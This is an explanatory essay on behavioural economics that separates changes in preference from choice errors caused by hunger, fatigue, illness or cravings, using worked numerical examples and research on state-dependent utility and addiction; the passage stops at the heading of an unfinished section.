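# Telling a change in what people value from a change in how well they choose, when hunger, fatigue or emotion is at work

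## What are the two explanations of a choice made hungry, tired or afraid?

Hunger, tiredness, alcohol, pain and fear change what people choose. Economists and psychologists explain such changes in two broad ways. A bodily or emotional condition may change what the options are worth to a person, as when thirst makes a glass of water worth more. Or it may leave their worth unchanged and affect how accurately the person picks the better one, as when a sleepy driver misses a turning he meant to take. Anyone who wants to forecast what people will do, advise them, or say whether a decision served them well needs to know which of these happened. The choices alone are often consistent with both explanations.

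Suppose a woman eats lunch every working day at a canteen that offers soup or salad. She takes the soup on 60 percent of days when she has had a large breakfast, and on 80 percent of days when she has skipped breakfast. The food, prices and company are the same on both sorts of day, so hunger must account for the 20-point difference. Soup may be worth more to her when she is hungry. Or she may always like soup slightly better, by the same small margin, but pay more attention to lunch when she is hungry and so follow that preference more reliably.

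Careless choice pulls frequencies towards 50 percent, the rate at which she would take soup if she tossed a coin, so carelessness alone cannot raise her rate from 60 percent when full to 80 percent when hungry. If hunger changed only how well she chose, it must have made her choose more reliably, which may seem backwards. If the figures were reversed, 80 percent when full and 60 percent when hungry, the fall could be because hunger distracted her or because soup had lost some of its appeal.

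### Utility, choice frequency and noise

Economists use the word utility for a number that measures how much an option is worth to a person overall. When that worth depends on the person's condition, they call it state-dependent utility and write it as u(x, s), the utility of option x to someone in state s. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, use it to describe a diner who wants an appetizer when full and a whole entree when hungry.

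Economists can't observe utility directly, so they usually infer it from behaviour, a method called revealed preference. If a person takes soup when she could have had salad, they infer that she ranks soup higher. This inference is reasonable for many choices. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, accept it when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. They are much less willing to infer a preference when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, because she may well misunderstand how risky that is, and her choice would then reflect that mistake as well as what she wants.

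In its simplest form, the method also cannot account for a figure like 60 percent, because it implies that someone who ranks soup above salad should take soup every day. Real people often choose differently when they face the same choice again, and they do so more often when the options are close in value. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) traces this pattern back to old experiments in which people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two lights was brighter. Economists therefore work with choice frequencies, the share of occasions on which a person takes each option, and use the word "noise" for whatever makes her depart at random from her ranking.

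Some invented numbers make the two explanations exact. Suppose soup is worth 1 point more to her than salad when she is full. Each day she misjudges that gap by an amount equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and +5, and she takes the soup if she judges the gap to be above zero. She takes the salad only when her error is below −1. Those errors cover 4 points of the 10-point range, so she takes salad 40 percent of the time and soup 60 percent.

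If she skips breakfast, either of two changes could lead her to take soup 80 percent of the time. Soup could become worth 3 points more than salad while her misjudgements stay as large as before, so that only those below −3 lead her to choose salad. Or soup could still be worth just 1 point more while her misjudgements shrink to a third of their old size. Economists call this kind of reliability precision. The higher it is, the more closely choices follow differences in utility. Tripling the gap in utility has the same effect on her choices as tripling precision, and the same is true for any other multiple.

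A choice error, strictly, is a choice that departs from what the person's own utility function ranks highest at the time, so some of this noise may not be error. On the days when she took the salad, she may have preferred it, in which case her ranking had changed briefly and her choice followed it. Some economists also think that people mix their choices on purpose. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people sometimes choose to randomise when offered the option, but they attribute ordinary inconsistency to noisy computation of value in the brain.

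### Errors that lean one way

Misjudgements are least serious when they average out to roughly zero, because a large number of choices then still shows what people tend to want, as Beshears and colleagues point out. Errors that lean in one direction, called bias, make the average misleading. Bias can produce the woman's figures as easily as noise or taste can.

Suppose she enjoys the soup 3 points more than the salad, but the soup is salty, her doctor has told her to cut down on salt, and she counts the salt as 2 points against it. The soup is then 1 point ahead, and she takes it 60 percent of the time. On hungry days she forgets about the salt, judges the soup to be 3 points ahead, and takes it 80 percent of the time, just as she would if it had become more valuable to her. This does little harm, since the soup was ahead anyway. But suppose the salt counts 4 points against the soup, so that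 the salad is the better lunch by her own reckoning. When full, she takes the soup 40 percent of the time. When hungry, she forgets the salt and still takes the soup 80 percent of the time, so most of her hungry lunches go against her own ranking. Evenly scattered noise could not cause this, because it can lower the favourite's share of choices towards half but not below it.

In this example, her choice at the counter doesn't show whether she forgot the salt, which would be a bias, or whether salt really matters less to a hungry person, which would be a change in taste.

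Bias can also enter through a forecast. Suppose the canteen takes orders at ten in the morning for lunch at one. She is full at ten but will be hungry by one, when soup will be worth 3 points more to her than salad. If she imagines her later appetite as halfway between her present one and what it will actually be, she puts the gap at 2 points and orders soup on 70 percent of days, rather than the 80 percent she would with an accurate forecast. She underestimates how much her tastes will differ once her state has changed, which economists call projection bias. The mistake is in her belief about her later ranking, not in either ranking itself. Krügel and Uhl (2021), in *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict*, are wary of inferring this mistake too quickly, because a person who preorders salad on a full stomach may know that she will want something heavier and disapprove, and her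 order would look the same.

A change in taste, by contrast, is not normally something a person can get wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck open *When Choices Are Mistakes* with the statistician Leonard Savage's remark that preferences, "being entirely subjective, cannot be in error". Yet Savage had just said that he had corrected an error by reversing one of his own preferences, which suggests that a change in taste can be hard to tell from the correction of a mistake.

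### One state, several effects

Hunger may work in both of these ways. In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) groups hunger, thirst, pain, craving, moods and emotions as "visceral factors". They feel good or bad in themselves, usually bad, and they change how desirable different goods and actions are. Up to a point, it makes sense to respond to them, for example by eating when hungry or taking a painkiller when in pain.

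According to Loewenstein, attention narrows in three ways as a factor such as hunger, pain or sleepiness grows stronger. First, people focus on whatever would relieve the condition, and other goods lose their value. Second, they focus on the present, but only for the goods concerned. A hungry person may be short-sighted when choosing between food now and food later, yet choose as usual between money now and money later. Third, they focus on themselves, so people in pain or in need of a drug tend to be selfish. Loewenstein uses sleepiness to show how the effect on decisions changes as a factor strengthens. A slightly sleepy person who leaves work early to catch up on rest has probably decided well. Someone who sleeps in because getting up is unpleasant for a minute may have decided badly, and a driver who falls asleep at the wheel has not made a decision to sleep at all.

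So by one o'clock the woman at the counter may value soup more, overlook the salt and be more careless about everything else. Her 80 percent would then reflect several effects, which could work in opposite directions. In the invented numbers, if hunger doubled both soup's lead over salad and the size of her misjudgements, she would take soup on exactly 60 percent of days, the same as without hunger. An unchanged frequency is therefore weak evidence that a state had no effect.

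Loewenstein prefers not to call any of this a change in taste. He reserves "taste" for likings that people store in memory and that change slowly, whereas hunger comes and goes within hours and implies no lasting change in the person. Economists who write u(x, s) combine both in a single function, so in their usage a person's tastes can change with hunger and change back after a meal.

### Two meanings of "state"

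The word "state" has two meanings in economics that are easy to confuse. It can mean a bodily condition, such as hunger. In the theory of decisions under uncertainty, it means a way the world might turn out, such as rain or dry weather tomorrow. Utility can depend on this second kind of state too, since an umbrella is worth more if it rains. A person can be hungry whether or not anything is uncertain, but both meanings apply when she orders lunch without knowing how hungry she will be.

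Köszegi and Rabin use both senses, and the contrast between their examples helps explain why hunger is such a hard case. They imagine someone who has watched a fair coin land heads six times and then accepts worse odds to bet on tails. The natural explanation is that she wrongly thinks tails is due, an error known as the gambler's fallacy. Hardly anyone would believe instead that money is worth more to her if tails comes up, because we assume a dollar is worth the same however the coin lands. We can't assume this about soup, which quite plausibly is worth more to a hungry person. Even for uncertain events, the assumption can fail. An investor with money in the stock market will be poorer if the market falls and will need each dollar more, so her bets on the market reflect that need as well as her beliefs.

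### What depends on the answer

Prediction comes first, since it involves no view about what is good for anyone. The canteen also sells apples and pears, and when the woman is full she takes the apple on 40 percent of days. What will she do when hungry? If all that hunger does is raise the worth of soup, the answer is still 40 percent. If hunger raises her precision with every choice of food, her mild liking for pears will show more clearly and the apples will drop to 20 percent. A manager who has watched only the soup counter has no way to choose between these forecasts. (Reality may be less tidy. Hunger might magnify the differences in worth between all foods alike, and then the fruit would move just as it does when precision rises.)

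Advice is harder, because each explanation calls for a different remedy. If soup is worth more to her when she is hungry, a friend who collects her lunch should bring soup on those days, and nothing needs correcting. If she chooses less reliably when full, it would help her to pause before ordering on the days she is full, even though she feels least need to then. If she forgets about the salt in the soup, a label would help. If she misjudges at ten what she will want at one, the canteen should take orders later. A remedy for one of these problems can be useless or harmful for another. For example, a rule against selling soup to hungry customers, on the theory that they were not thinking clearly, would deprive her of it when it might do her the most good.

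Krügel and Uhl doubt that an outside adviser can usually tell what caused a change in someone's choices, and they suspect that advisers who take sides do so partly out of ideology. Beshears and colleagues are more hopeful. They want governments to advise people as a doctor does, leaving them free to ignore the advice, and only where several different measures of people's interests agree. That rule is sensible, but it gives an adviser little help when a person's choices while hungry conflict with her opinions when rested, and someone must first decide whose judgement counts.

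The two explanations also differ in how well her choices serve her. If every salad in the invented example counts as an error, she errs on 40 percent of days when she is full and loses 1 point each time, an average of 0.4 points per lunch. When she is hungry, she chooses soup on 80 percent of days and errs on only 20 percent. If her precision has risen, each error still loses her 1 point, so the average loss halves to 0.2. If soup has become more valuable, each error loses her 3 points, so the average loss rises by half to 0.6.

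No amount of such data would settle the question alone. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that choices alone can never show which situations leave people better off, even with unlimited data and fully rational people, because well-being may depend on the options available as well as the one chosen. Someone might always choose candy over an apple, yet be happier when only the apple is available. So any conclusion about welfare must rest on some assumption that choices cannot test.

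Kőszegi and Rabin do not see this as a reason to give up. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* returns to the person who thinks tails is due, now betting for fruit after three heads in a row. She turns down a gamble that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and takes one that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. To an observer who assumes she makes no mistakes, she seems to give up a piece of fruit for nothing. An observer who knows about her error can see that she likes oranges better than apples, because she gave up a piece of fruit to win oranges on tails, the outcome she expects.

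## How do economic models let a bodily state change what a person values?

Economists who treat hunger as a change in what things are worth to a person usually assume that she always chooses what she values most at the time, whether she is hungry or full. They write her utility as u(c, s), where s is again her state and c is everything she consumes rather than one option on a menu.

Most of these models use marginal utility, the extra utility a person gets from having a little more of something. It normally falls as the amount grows, so a second sandwich adds less than the first. Hunger raises the marginal utility of food, so the second sandwich is worth more to a hungry person than to a full one. Hunger may leave the marginal utility of a magazine unchanged.

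### Hunger in numbers

Suppose the woman from the canteen has 12 dollars a day to divide between food and other things, such as magazines. She spends f dollars on food and g dollars on the rest, and her utility is

u = a(s) ln f + ln g,

where ln is the natural logarithm, a function that rises more and more slowly and so gives each extra dollar a smaller effect than the last. The number a(s) is the weight she puts on food. It is 1 when she is full and 2 when she is hungry.

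With this function, the marginal utility of a dollar is a/f if she spends it on food and 1/g if she spends it on other things. While one is higher, she can gain by moving a little money to it. She does best when they are equal, which happens when f is a times g. She therefore spends 6 dollars on food and 6 on other things on a full day, and 8 on food and 4 on other things on a hungry day.

Each budget gives her the most utility in the state she chooses it in. If she spent 6 and 6 when hungry, her utility would be 5.38 instead of 5.55, and if she spent 8 and 4 when full, it would be 3.47 instead of 3.58. When hungry, she buys fewer magazines even though she likes them just as much, because she now gets more from spending the money on food. Someone who saw only her magazine purchases might wrongly conclude that hunger had made her like magazines less.

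### Can her tastes have stayed the same?

Some economists would say that this woman's tastes have not changed. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists treat tastes as stable and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. On their view, people seldom want goods for their own sake. They combine goods with time and skill to produce the things they do want, and their taste for those things does not change.

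The same idea can be applied to hunger by treating the state as one more ingredient. She wants the satisfaction of eating, and she gets more of it from the same plate when she is hungry. In the example, suppose satisfaction is f raised to the power a, where a is 1 when she is full and 2 when she is hungry. Then 6 dollars of food yields 6 units of satisfaction when she is full and 36 when she is hungry. Her utility in every state is the logarithm of satisfaction plus the logarithm of g. This is the original function in another form, because the logarithm of f squared is twice the logarithm of f. She buys the same things under both descriptions, so her purchases can't show which one is right.

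An article of the same title in Mises Daily calls startling Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". Someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and prefers vanilla now would ordinarily say that her tastes had changed. That is a fair point about how people talk, but economists hold tastes fixed because they could explain anything if they were free to invent a new taste for every new piece of behaviour. The same problem arises if they can freely decide how hunger turns food into satisfaction. Under either description, the model has content only if someone measures hunger separately, for example by the hours since a person's last meal, and uses the same measure to explain many different purchases.

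### Cues

Cues in a person's surroundings can also trigger a state that changes what she values. Laibson (2001), in *A cue-theory of consumption*, draws on psychological experiments in which people or animals repeatedly encounter a cue and a good together, until the cue alone makes the good more desirable. For someone who has always smoked with friends in a bar, the smell of the bar raises the marginal utility of a cigarette. In Laibson's model of rational choice, the person knows how cues affect her, and her sensitivity to them depends on what she has consumed in their presence before.

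One consequence is that a rational person may give something up to avoid a temptation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a former smoker is away from the bar. A cigarette would give her 2 points of pleasure but take away 3 points of later health, so she doesn't smoke and scores zero. In the bar, she would lose 4 points by resisting the craving. Smoking there gives her 1 point of pleasure and takes away the same 3 points of health, for a total of −2, so she is right to smoke. At the cinema she would have scored zero, so she should be willing to give up as much as 2 points of fun to spend the evening there instead.

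In the model, she should avoid going to the bar, but smoking would be her best choice once she was there. Her friends might instead conclude that she thinks smoking there would be a mistake. Laibson uses the same mechanism to explain why preferences can change from one moment to the next, why people suddenly become impatient when a cue appears, and how firms package and position their goods. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* instead explains similar behaviour by describing the person as two selves, and extends the idea to cues that change how generous people are or how much risk they take.

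### What her choices reveal if she never errs

An economist who watches the woman shop on enough days can learn her ranking within each state. When hungry, she prefers 8 dollars of food and 4 of other things to an even split, and when full she prefers the even split. Her daily shopping cannot show whether a dollar does her more good on a hungry day than on a full one, because multiplying her hungry utility function by ten would still leave her spending 8 and 4.

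To compare the two states, an economist needs a choice that moves money from one to the other, and the person has to make it in advance. Suppose that on Sunday she divides 24 dollars between Monday, when she will be full, and Tuesday, when she will be hungry. If she has m dollars for the day and spends them as well as she can, the marginal utility of another dollar is 2/m on Monday and 3/m on Tuesday. With equal budgets, a dollar is worth 50 percent more to her on Tuesday. The best plan makes the two marginal utilities equal, so she allots 14.40 dollars to Tuesday and 9.60 to Monday.

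If every number in her hungry utility function were two thirds as large, she would still spend two thirds of her money on food on Tuesday. But her Sunday plan would change to 12 dollars for each day, because a dollar would then be worth the same to her on both days. We can therefore infer the scale of her utility in one state relative to the other from her plan, but not from her daily shopping.

Insurance is the same kind of plan for people who do not know which state is coming. They pay premiums while they are well and receive money if they fall ill, so a person who expects money to be more useful to her in illness should buy more cover. To infer that expectation from the cover she buys, an economist also has to know how likely she thinks illness is. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2023) shows why: probabilities and utilities can be rescaled together without changing any of her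 choices.

A dollar may be worth more to a shopper on hungry days, but that doesn't show whether she is better or worse off on those days. Suppose she gets an extra 100 points of utility on every hungry day, whatever she buys. Economists write this addition as k(s), a number that depends on her state s but not on what she consumes. She will plan and shop just as she did before, because her choices don't affect k(s). The same would be true if k(s) were minus 100, so even a perfect plan doesn't reveal it.

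This holds only if her choices don't affect which state she ends up in. The former smoker who pays to spend the evening at the cinema is choosing between states, and if she foresees both evenings correctly, her choice shows which state she would be better off in. Such evidence is rarely available for arthritis, because people can seldom choose whether to have it.

### Is money worth less to someone who is ill?

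Economists have tried hardest to measure this kind of utility for health. A chronic disease lasts far longer than hunger or sleepiness, but it enters u(c, s) in the same way, and a good deal of money depends on how it changes the value of spending. If people get less out of spending when they are ill, they should save less for old age and buy less generous insurance, and if they get more, they should do the opposite.

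Illness could raise or lower the benefit a person gets from spending. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2009) point out in *Approaches to Estimating the Health State Dependence of the Utility Function* that an ill person may get little from a holiday but a great deal from prepared meals or help with washing. They describe two groups of methods for estimating the effect. Economists can measure how much people are willing to pay to move money into or out of periods of illness, or they can measure how much people's well-being changes when they fall ill and compare that change between richer and poorer people. Finkelstein and colleagues think both approaches are useful but limited.

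In *Utility Functions That Depend on Health Status*, Viscusi and Evans (1990) used an approach of the first kind. They asked workers at chemical plants how much more pay they would want if their jobs involved a more dangerous chemical, and concluded from the answers that an injury would make money worth less to them. Insurance purchases are awkward to use as evidence because how much cover someone buys also depends on how much she dislikes risk, whether she wants to leave money to her children, and whether she will use more medical care once someone else is paying. And in many countries sickness insurance is compulsory, so there is no choice to observe.

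The best-known estimate comes from the second approach. In *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?* (2013), Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo used the Health and Retirement Study, which repeatedly interviews the same older Americans. They counted each person's chronic diseases and estimated their long-run income. Their main measure of utility was whether the person reported being happy for most of the past week. They then tested whether income makes as much difference to the happiness of people with more diseases as it does for people with fewer.

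Suppose that 80 percent of poorer people and 90 percent of richer people are happy when healthy, and that 60 and 68 percent are happy when ill. Higher income then goes with a gain of 10 points among the healthy but only 8 among the ill, which suggests that the marginal utility of money is a fifth lower in illness. The fall in happiness with illness would not be enough to show this by itself. The actual estimate was similar in size. A one standard deviation increase in the number of chronic diseases (a typical difference between people in the survey) went with a marginal utility of consumption 10 to 25 percent lower than with no chronic disease.

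This method can work even if people planned badly, but it assumes that answers about happiness track utility, and that any change illness makes to how people use the word "happy" is the same for rich and poor.

### Newer estimates, and why they disagree

Two recent studies of spending agree with Finkelstein and colleagues that worse health lowers marginal utility, the benefit people get from spending a little more. In *Old Age Risks, Consumption, and Insurance*, Blundell, Borella and colleagues (2024) looked at temporary dips in health among Americans over 65. A dip of one standard deviation went with a 2.4 percent cut in spending on everyday goods and services, and a 5.6 percent cut among the poorest fifth. People might cut back because medical bills have left them short of money, or because spending has become less worthwhile. Blundell and colleagues used a model of saving and spending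 to separate these explanations, and attributed 98.3 percent of the average cut, and 94.1 percent of the cut among the poorest fifth, to lower marginal utility.

That split depends on the model, but there is also more direct evidence. When these households temporarily lost income, they cut back on necessities such as food and utilities as well as on luxuries such as leisure activities. When they were ill, they cut back only on luxuries. Even with total spending held fixed, sick people bought a different mix of goods from healthy people, which is hard to explain by a lack of money. Like the woman's move from magazines to food, this is a new ranking in a new state, and it can be seen without any assumption about her plans.

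Leive and Sun (2025), in *Fit to consume*, used more frequent data, from a monthly survey of 12,742 people in Singapore, most of them in their fifties and sixties. They built an index of health from seven chronic conditions and tracked how each person's spending changed as the index changed. A fall of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a drop in spending of about 1.5 percent.

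To infer utility from spending, Leive and Sun assume that people plan well, so that the last dollar they spend is worth the same to them whether they are sick or healthy. If people spend less when sick, an extra dollar at any given level of spending must be worth less to them then. How much less depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar (its marginal utility) falls as spending rises, which Leive and Sun estimated from people's answers to questions about hypothetical gambles with their income. They conclude that marginal utility is 3.5 percent higher for each standard deviation of better health. In a simple simulation, this effect lowers optimal retirement saving by 1.4 percent.

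The figure is much smaller than the 10 to 25 percent in the American study, although a standard deviation of a health index does not represent the same amount of illness as a standard deviation of a disease count. Leive and Sun found that people with large balances in their medical savings accounts cut their spending about as much as those with small ones, which suggests that they did not cut it simply because they were short of money. Leive and Sun also left out the months around a hospital stay, when people may spend less because they can't get to the shops. The effect shrank but did not disappear.

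Evidence from Germany points the other way. In *Income–Well‐Being Gradient in Sickness and Health*, Kanninen, Böckerman and Suoniemi (2026) followed 6,994 people of working age who had some years with more than six weeks of sick leave and some years without. Extra income was associated with a larger rise in life satisfaction in the sick years than in the others. They describe sickness as a bill of about 5,000 euros a year. On this account, a sick person with 30,000 euros values another euro as much as a healthy person with 25,000 does. Sickness also lowered satisfaction by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, regardless of income. They leave this drop out of their insurance calculations because it is a k(s) term, which doesn't affect the value of an extra euro.

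Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Kanninen and colleagues used the whole satisfaction scale, whereas Finkelstein and colleagues used a yes-or-no measure of happiness. When Kanninen and colleagues reduced their scale to two categories, their estimate was no longer statistically significant in most versions. The two studies also covered different people with different needs. A German worker on long sick leave still has a household to run, perhaps with new expenses, while an American of 75 with heart disease and arthritis may have given up travelling for good. Illness may not have a single effect on how useful money is, just as hunger can make money more useful in a restaurant and less useful in a bookshop.

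The effect of illness on what people value could also depend on income. De Donder, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Income Gradients in Health-State Dependence*, studied 17,931 Europeans aged 65 and over and estimated how much more income an ill person would need to make ends meet as easily as before. The average was between 2 and 18 percent, depending on how they defined bad health. Poorer people needed more income than before, while the richest needed less. De Donder and colleagues conclude from this that illness lowers the marginal utility of consumption for people on low incomes and raises it for those at the top.

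The survey result is interesting, but the conclusion about marginal utility is fragile because it relies on comparing levels of satisfaction in the two states, which is sensitive to k(s). In De Donder and colleagues' model, utility depends on the logarithm of consumption, and illness multiplies that logarithm by a number. Changing the unit of money therefore adds a different constant in each state. They count income in euros. If they had counted it in millions of euros, the same answers would have implied the opposite signs.

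### What a plan assumes about foresight

Any estimate that relies on people's plans also relies on their forecasts. The chemical workers had to imagine what money would be worth to them after an injury that most of them had never had. Leive and Sun assume that people's expectations about their future health are right on average. They offer some evidence for this, since the chances people gave of developing a chronic condition were closely related to how often such conditions appeared. But to plan well, people must predict not only how likely they are to fall ill but also how much they would enjoy things like a restaurant meal once they are.

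A planner must also want to satisfy the tastes she will have later, and she may not, as with the salad ordered on a full stomach. Krügel and Uhl also imagine someone who orders a custom-made surfboard in summer, although she knows that in winter she would rather spend the money on a snowboard.

Suppose the woman draws up her Sunday budget after a large lunch and, because of projection bias, expects to put a weight of 1.5 on food on Tuesday, when the true weight will be 2. She then sets aside 13.33 dollars for Tuesday instead of 14.40. An economist who assumes her forecast is correct will infer from this budget that hunger makes a dollar worth 25 percent more to her, when it actually makes it worth 50 percent more. A woman who correctly expected a 25 percent increase would have drawn up the same budget.

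## How do economic models let a state cause mistakes?

The woman who set aside too little money for the Tuesday when she would be hungry misjudged the future. People can also misjudge the options in front of them, and tired people often do. According to Loewenstein, lawyers who question a witness before a trial begin with harmless background and save the damaging questions until the witness tires. By then he is more likely to make mistakes. He is also more likely to concede a point just to end the session, and wanting it to end may be reasonable after a long day of questions.

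To model mistakes caused by a state such as hunger, an economist needs a utility function, which specifies what the person wants, and a rule for how her choices depart from it. The state changes the rule, though it may also change the utility function.

### Noisier choices

Economists most often describe random mistakes with the logit rule. The chance that a person in state s chooses option a over option b is

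P(a over b) = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(s)[u(a, s) − u(b, s)])),

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The number λ(s) is her precision. When it is zero, she picks each option half the time, however much better one of them is.

Suppose soup is worth 2 points more than salad to the woman at the canteen, and her precision is 1 after a good night's sleep and 0.5 after a bad one. She chooses soup on 88 percent of days when she has slept well and 73 percent when she has slept badly. She likes soup just as much after a bad night, but she chooses salad by mistake more often.

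In the earlier canteen examples, her misjudgements were equally likely to fall anywhere between fixed limits. Under the logit rule, they cluster around zero, with an occasional large one. When soup is 1 point ahead, raising her chance of choosing it from 60 to 80 percent requires precision to triple under the first assumption, but to increase by a factor of 3.4 under the logit rule. Economists can't observe misjudgements directly, so their estimate of how much a state has changed someone's precision depends partly on the distribution they assume.

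Under the logit rule, tiredness increases the average loss most when one option is moderately better than the other. If the dishes are only 0.5 points apart, halving her precision raises her average loss per lunch by just 0.03 points, because it hardly matters which one she eats. If they are 2 points apart, the loss rises by 0.30 points. At 12 points apart, the increase is again only 0.03 points, because even after a bad night she almost never picks the worse dish.

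Under a simpler rule, called a tremble, the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much better one option is. In state s, the person picks at random between two options with probability ε(s), and otherwise she takes the better one. Half of her random picks are right by luck, so she errs with probability ε(s)/2. If ε is 0.1 when she is rested and 0.3 when she is tired, her error rate rises from 5 to 15 percent, whether the dishes are almost equally good or one would make her ill.

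Trembles are suited to modeling slips, such as pressing the wrong button, while the logit rule is suited to mistakes people make because the options are close in value. One way to tell the two kinds of mistake apart is to offer a choice that should be easy for anyone, such as the same bowl of soup at two very different prices. If a tired person still pays the higher price fairly often, she is probably making slips.

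Neither rule favours one option over another, so the dish she takes more often is still the one she values more. But a state can also bias her errors toward one option.

### Overlooked features

One way this can happen is through attention. Suppose an option has several features, such as taste, price and effect on health, each of which adds to its worth or takes something away. A person who overlooks some of them judges option x to be worth

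m₁(s)v₁(x, s) + m₂(s)v₂(x, s) + …,

where v₁ and v₂ are what the features contribute and each m is a number between 0 and 1 for how much attention she gives that feature in state s. Her true utility is the same sum with every m equal to 1.

In the example of the salty soup, taste put the soup 3 points ahead of the salad and salt took off 4, so the salad was the better lunch by 1 point. If hunger makes her count the salt at three quarters of its proper weight, the two dishes seem equally good. If she counts it at half, the soup seems 1 point better, and with the same random misjudgements as before she chooses the soup, the worse lunch, on 60 percent of days.

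Her order alone does not show whether hunger has changed m₂, which would be a mistake, or v₂, which would not. It would help to know whether she looks at the label, or whether a reminder about the salt changes her order while she is still hungry. She already knew about the salt, so if she switches back to the salad after the reminder, she had probably overlooked the salt.

Some oversights are also sensible. Reading labels takes more effort after a bad night's sleep, so a tired shopper who skips the small print on a jar of jam may save herself more trouble than the wrong jam would cause. Whether she has made a mistake depends on whether the economist counts the effort of reading as part of her utility.

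Explanations of this type have become more popular in economics. *Cognitive turn*, an overview of recent work, describes an effort to explain odd choices by limits on how people attend to, remember and weigh information, rather than by odd preferences.

### When a reasonable urge becomes too strong

Attention can narrow drastically. Loewenstein cites cocaine addicts who reported that during binges food, sleep, money and the people they loved lost all significance. The addicts may have stopped thinking about these things, or they may have temporarily stopped valuing them. Loewenstein does not have to decide which in *Out of Control*, because he uses a different test to separate a reasonable response from an excessive one.

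He gives each good a desired value, which the person herself regards as being in her interest, and an actual value, which is implied by what she does. Hunger can raise both, and as long as they rise together she is right to eat more. His first proposition is that the actual value increasingly exceeds the desired value as hunger, pain or fear grows stronger.

Suppose the woman thinks a sandwich is worth 4 dollars when she is slightly hungry, 6 when she is hungry and 8 when she is ravenous, but is willing to pay 4, 7 and 12. From slight to ravenous hunger, the price she will pay rises by 8 dollars. Half of that rise matches the increase in what she thinks the sandwich is worth, and the other half is excess.

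Much of the support for this distinction comes from people's own accounts of acting against their judgement. People with phobias usually know that the thing they fear is harmless, but their fear stops them from acting on that knowledge. Loewenstein also cites a former heroin addict who, after a long period without the drug, rushed out of his house to find some, knowing it would be disastrous.

On this view, people see themselves as irrational mainly when an urge is strong enough to override their judgement but still leaves them making a decision, unlike the driver who falls asleep. They watch themselves act against their own interest and say afterwards that they don't know what got into them. Loewenstein accepts that this makes irrationality a subjective perception, not an objective fact.

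This test gives awkward results in some cases, such as when a furious man believes he ought to send an insulting letter. His actual and desired values then agree, so by this test he makes no mistake, even if he is ashamed of the letter the next morning.

Desired value is also difficult to measure, because people do not always act on it. Loewenstein therefore offers another proposition that doesn't require measuring it: if a person becomes hungrier by the same amount today and tomorrow, food today gains value relative to food tomorrow. For example, someone who will be mildly hungry on both days might be indifferent between one sandwich now and two tomorrow. If she will be ravenous on both days, she will take the one now. He considers this version especially suitable for experiments. But it no longer refers to the person's interests, so an experiment that confirmed it would show that hunger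 makes people impatient for food, but not that their impatience is a mistake.

### Cues that take over

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, offer a model in which the mistake is much starker. A person is always in one of two modes. In the cold mode she considers all her options and their consequences, and takes the one she prefers. In the hot mode, which a cue such as the smell of a bar can trigger, she takes the drug whatever her preferences are. If p is the chance that she enters the hot mode, then

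chance that she uses the drug = p + (1 − p)q,

where q is 1 if she would choose the drug in the cold mode and 0 if she would not. So she may use it by choice on some occasions and by mistake on others. The chance p rises with past use and also depends on how she lives, since a party exposes her to more cues than an evening at home. She understands this and plans around it.

Suppose the former smoker values an evening at the bar 2 points more than one at the cinema, where she has no risk of smoking, and a cigarette leaves her 3 points worse off wherever she smokes it. If the chance of entering the hot mode at the bar is 50 percent, she expects to lose 1.5 points by smoking, so she should still go. She will smoke on half of those evenings, and each cigarette will be a mistake, although going to the bar was not. If the chance is 80 percent, she expects to lose 2.4 points and should choose the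 cinema.

She may also avoid the bar in Laibson's model, but the two models imply different advice for a friend who finds her there holding a packet. Taking it away would leave her 2 points worse off in the earlier example of Laibson's model, but 3 points better off in the other model's hot mode.

Bernheim and Rangel base the hot mode on brain research, which *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel 2005) describes for readers outside the field. When a monkey learns that a signal comes before a reward, part of its dopamine system begins to respond to the signal instead of the reward, and responds more strongly when the expected reward is larger. Bernheim and Rangel interpret this response as a forecast of pleasure. Addictive drugs act on the same system directly, so the brain learns to forecast more pleasure than the drug will bring. Experiments on rats also suggest that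 wanting and liking are separate. Injecting amphetamine into one part of the system made rats want a reward more without making them like it more. Researchers judged liking by the rats' facial expressions.

These findings make it plausible that an urge can be stronger than the enjoyment that follows. They are weaker evidence for a hot mode in which a person takes the drug no matter what. Bernheim and Rangel themselves note that even severely addicted people sometimes resist cravings for long periods, so the hot mode is best understood as a simplification.

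Their other evidence comes from how addicts behave. In 2000, 70 percent of smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41 percent stopped for at least a day trying to, but only 4.7 percent managed more than three months. Some addicts check into locked clinics, often because they expect to have cravings there and want to be unable to act on them. This is hard to explain if giving in to a craving is the best response to it, and easier if giving in is a mistake. But a person might also lock herself up because she disapproves of tastes she knows she will have.

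In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a smoker in the hot mode buys cigarettes at any price, so a tax does not stop her and leaves her with less money for everything else. They therefore argue that taxing an addictive drug can sometimes do harm, even if people use too much of it. The model is still consistent with the fact that total drug use falls when prices rise, because people in the cold mode respond to prices.

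Bernheim and Rangel contrast their hot mode with Loewenstein's. As they read him, a person overcome by a craving maximises a false utility function, while in their model she stops maximising utility altogether. He also argues that people must partly misunderstand themselves to behave like addicts, but the addicts in Bernheim and Rangel's model know their own weakness and sometimes give in to it anyway.

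However, a choice made in a "hot" state is not necessarily a mistake. In Pennesi's two-selves model, a cue gives the hot self more influence over the decision, and a picture of a starving child can lead someone to donate by arousing a more generous self. Few people would call that donation a mistake just because the picture prompted it.

### Forecasts made in the wrong state

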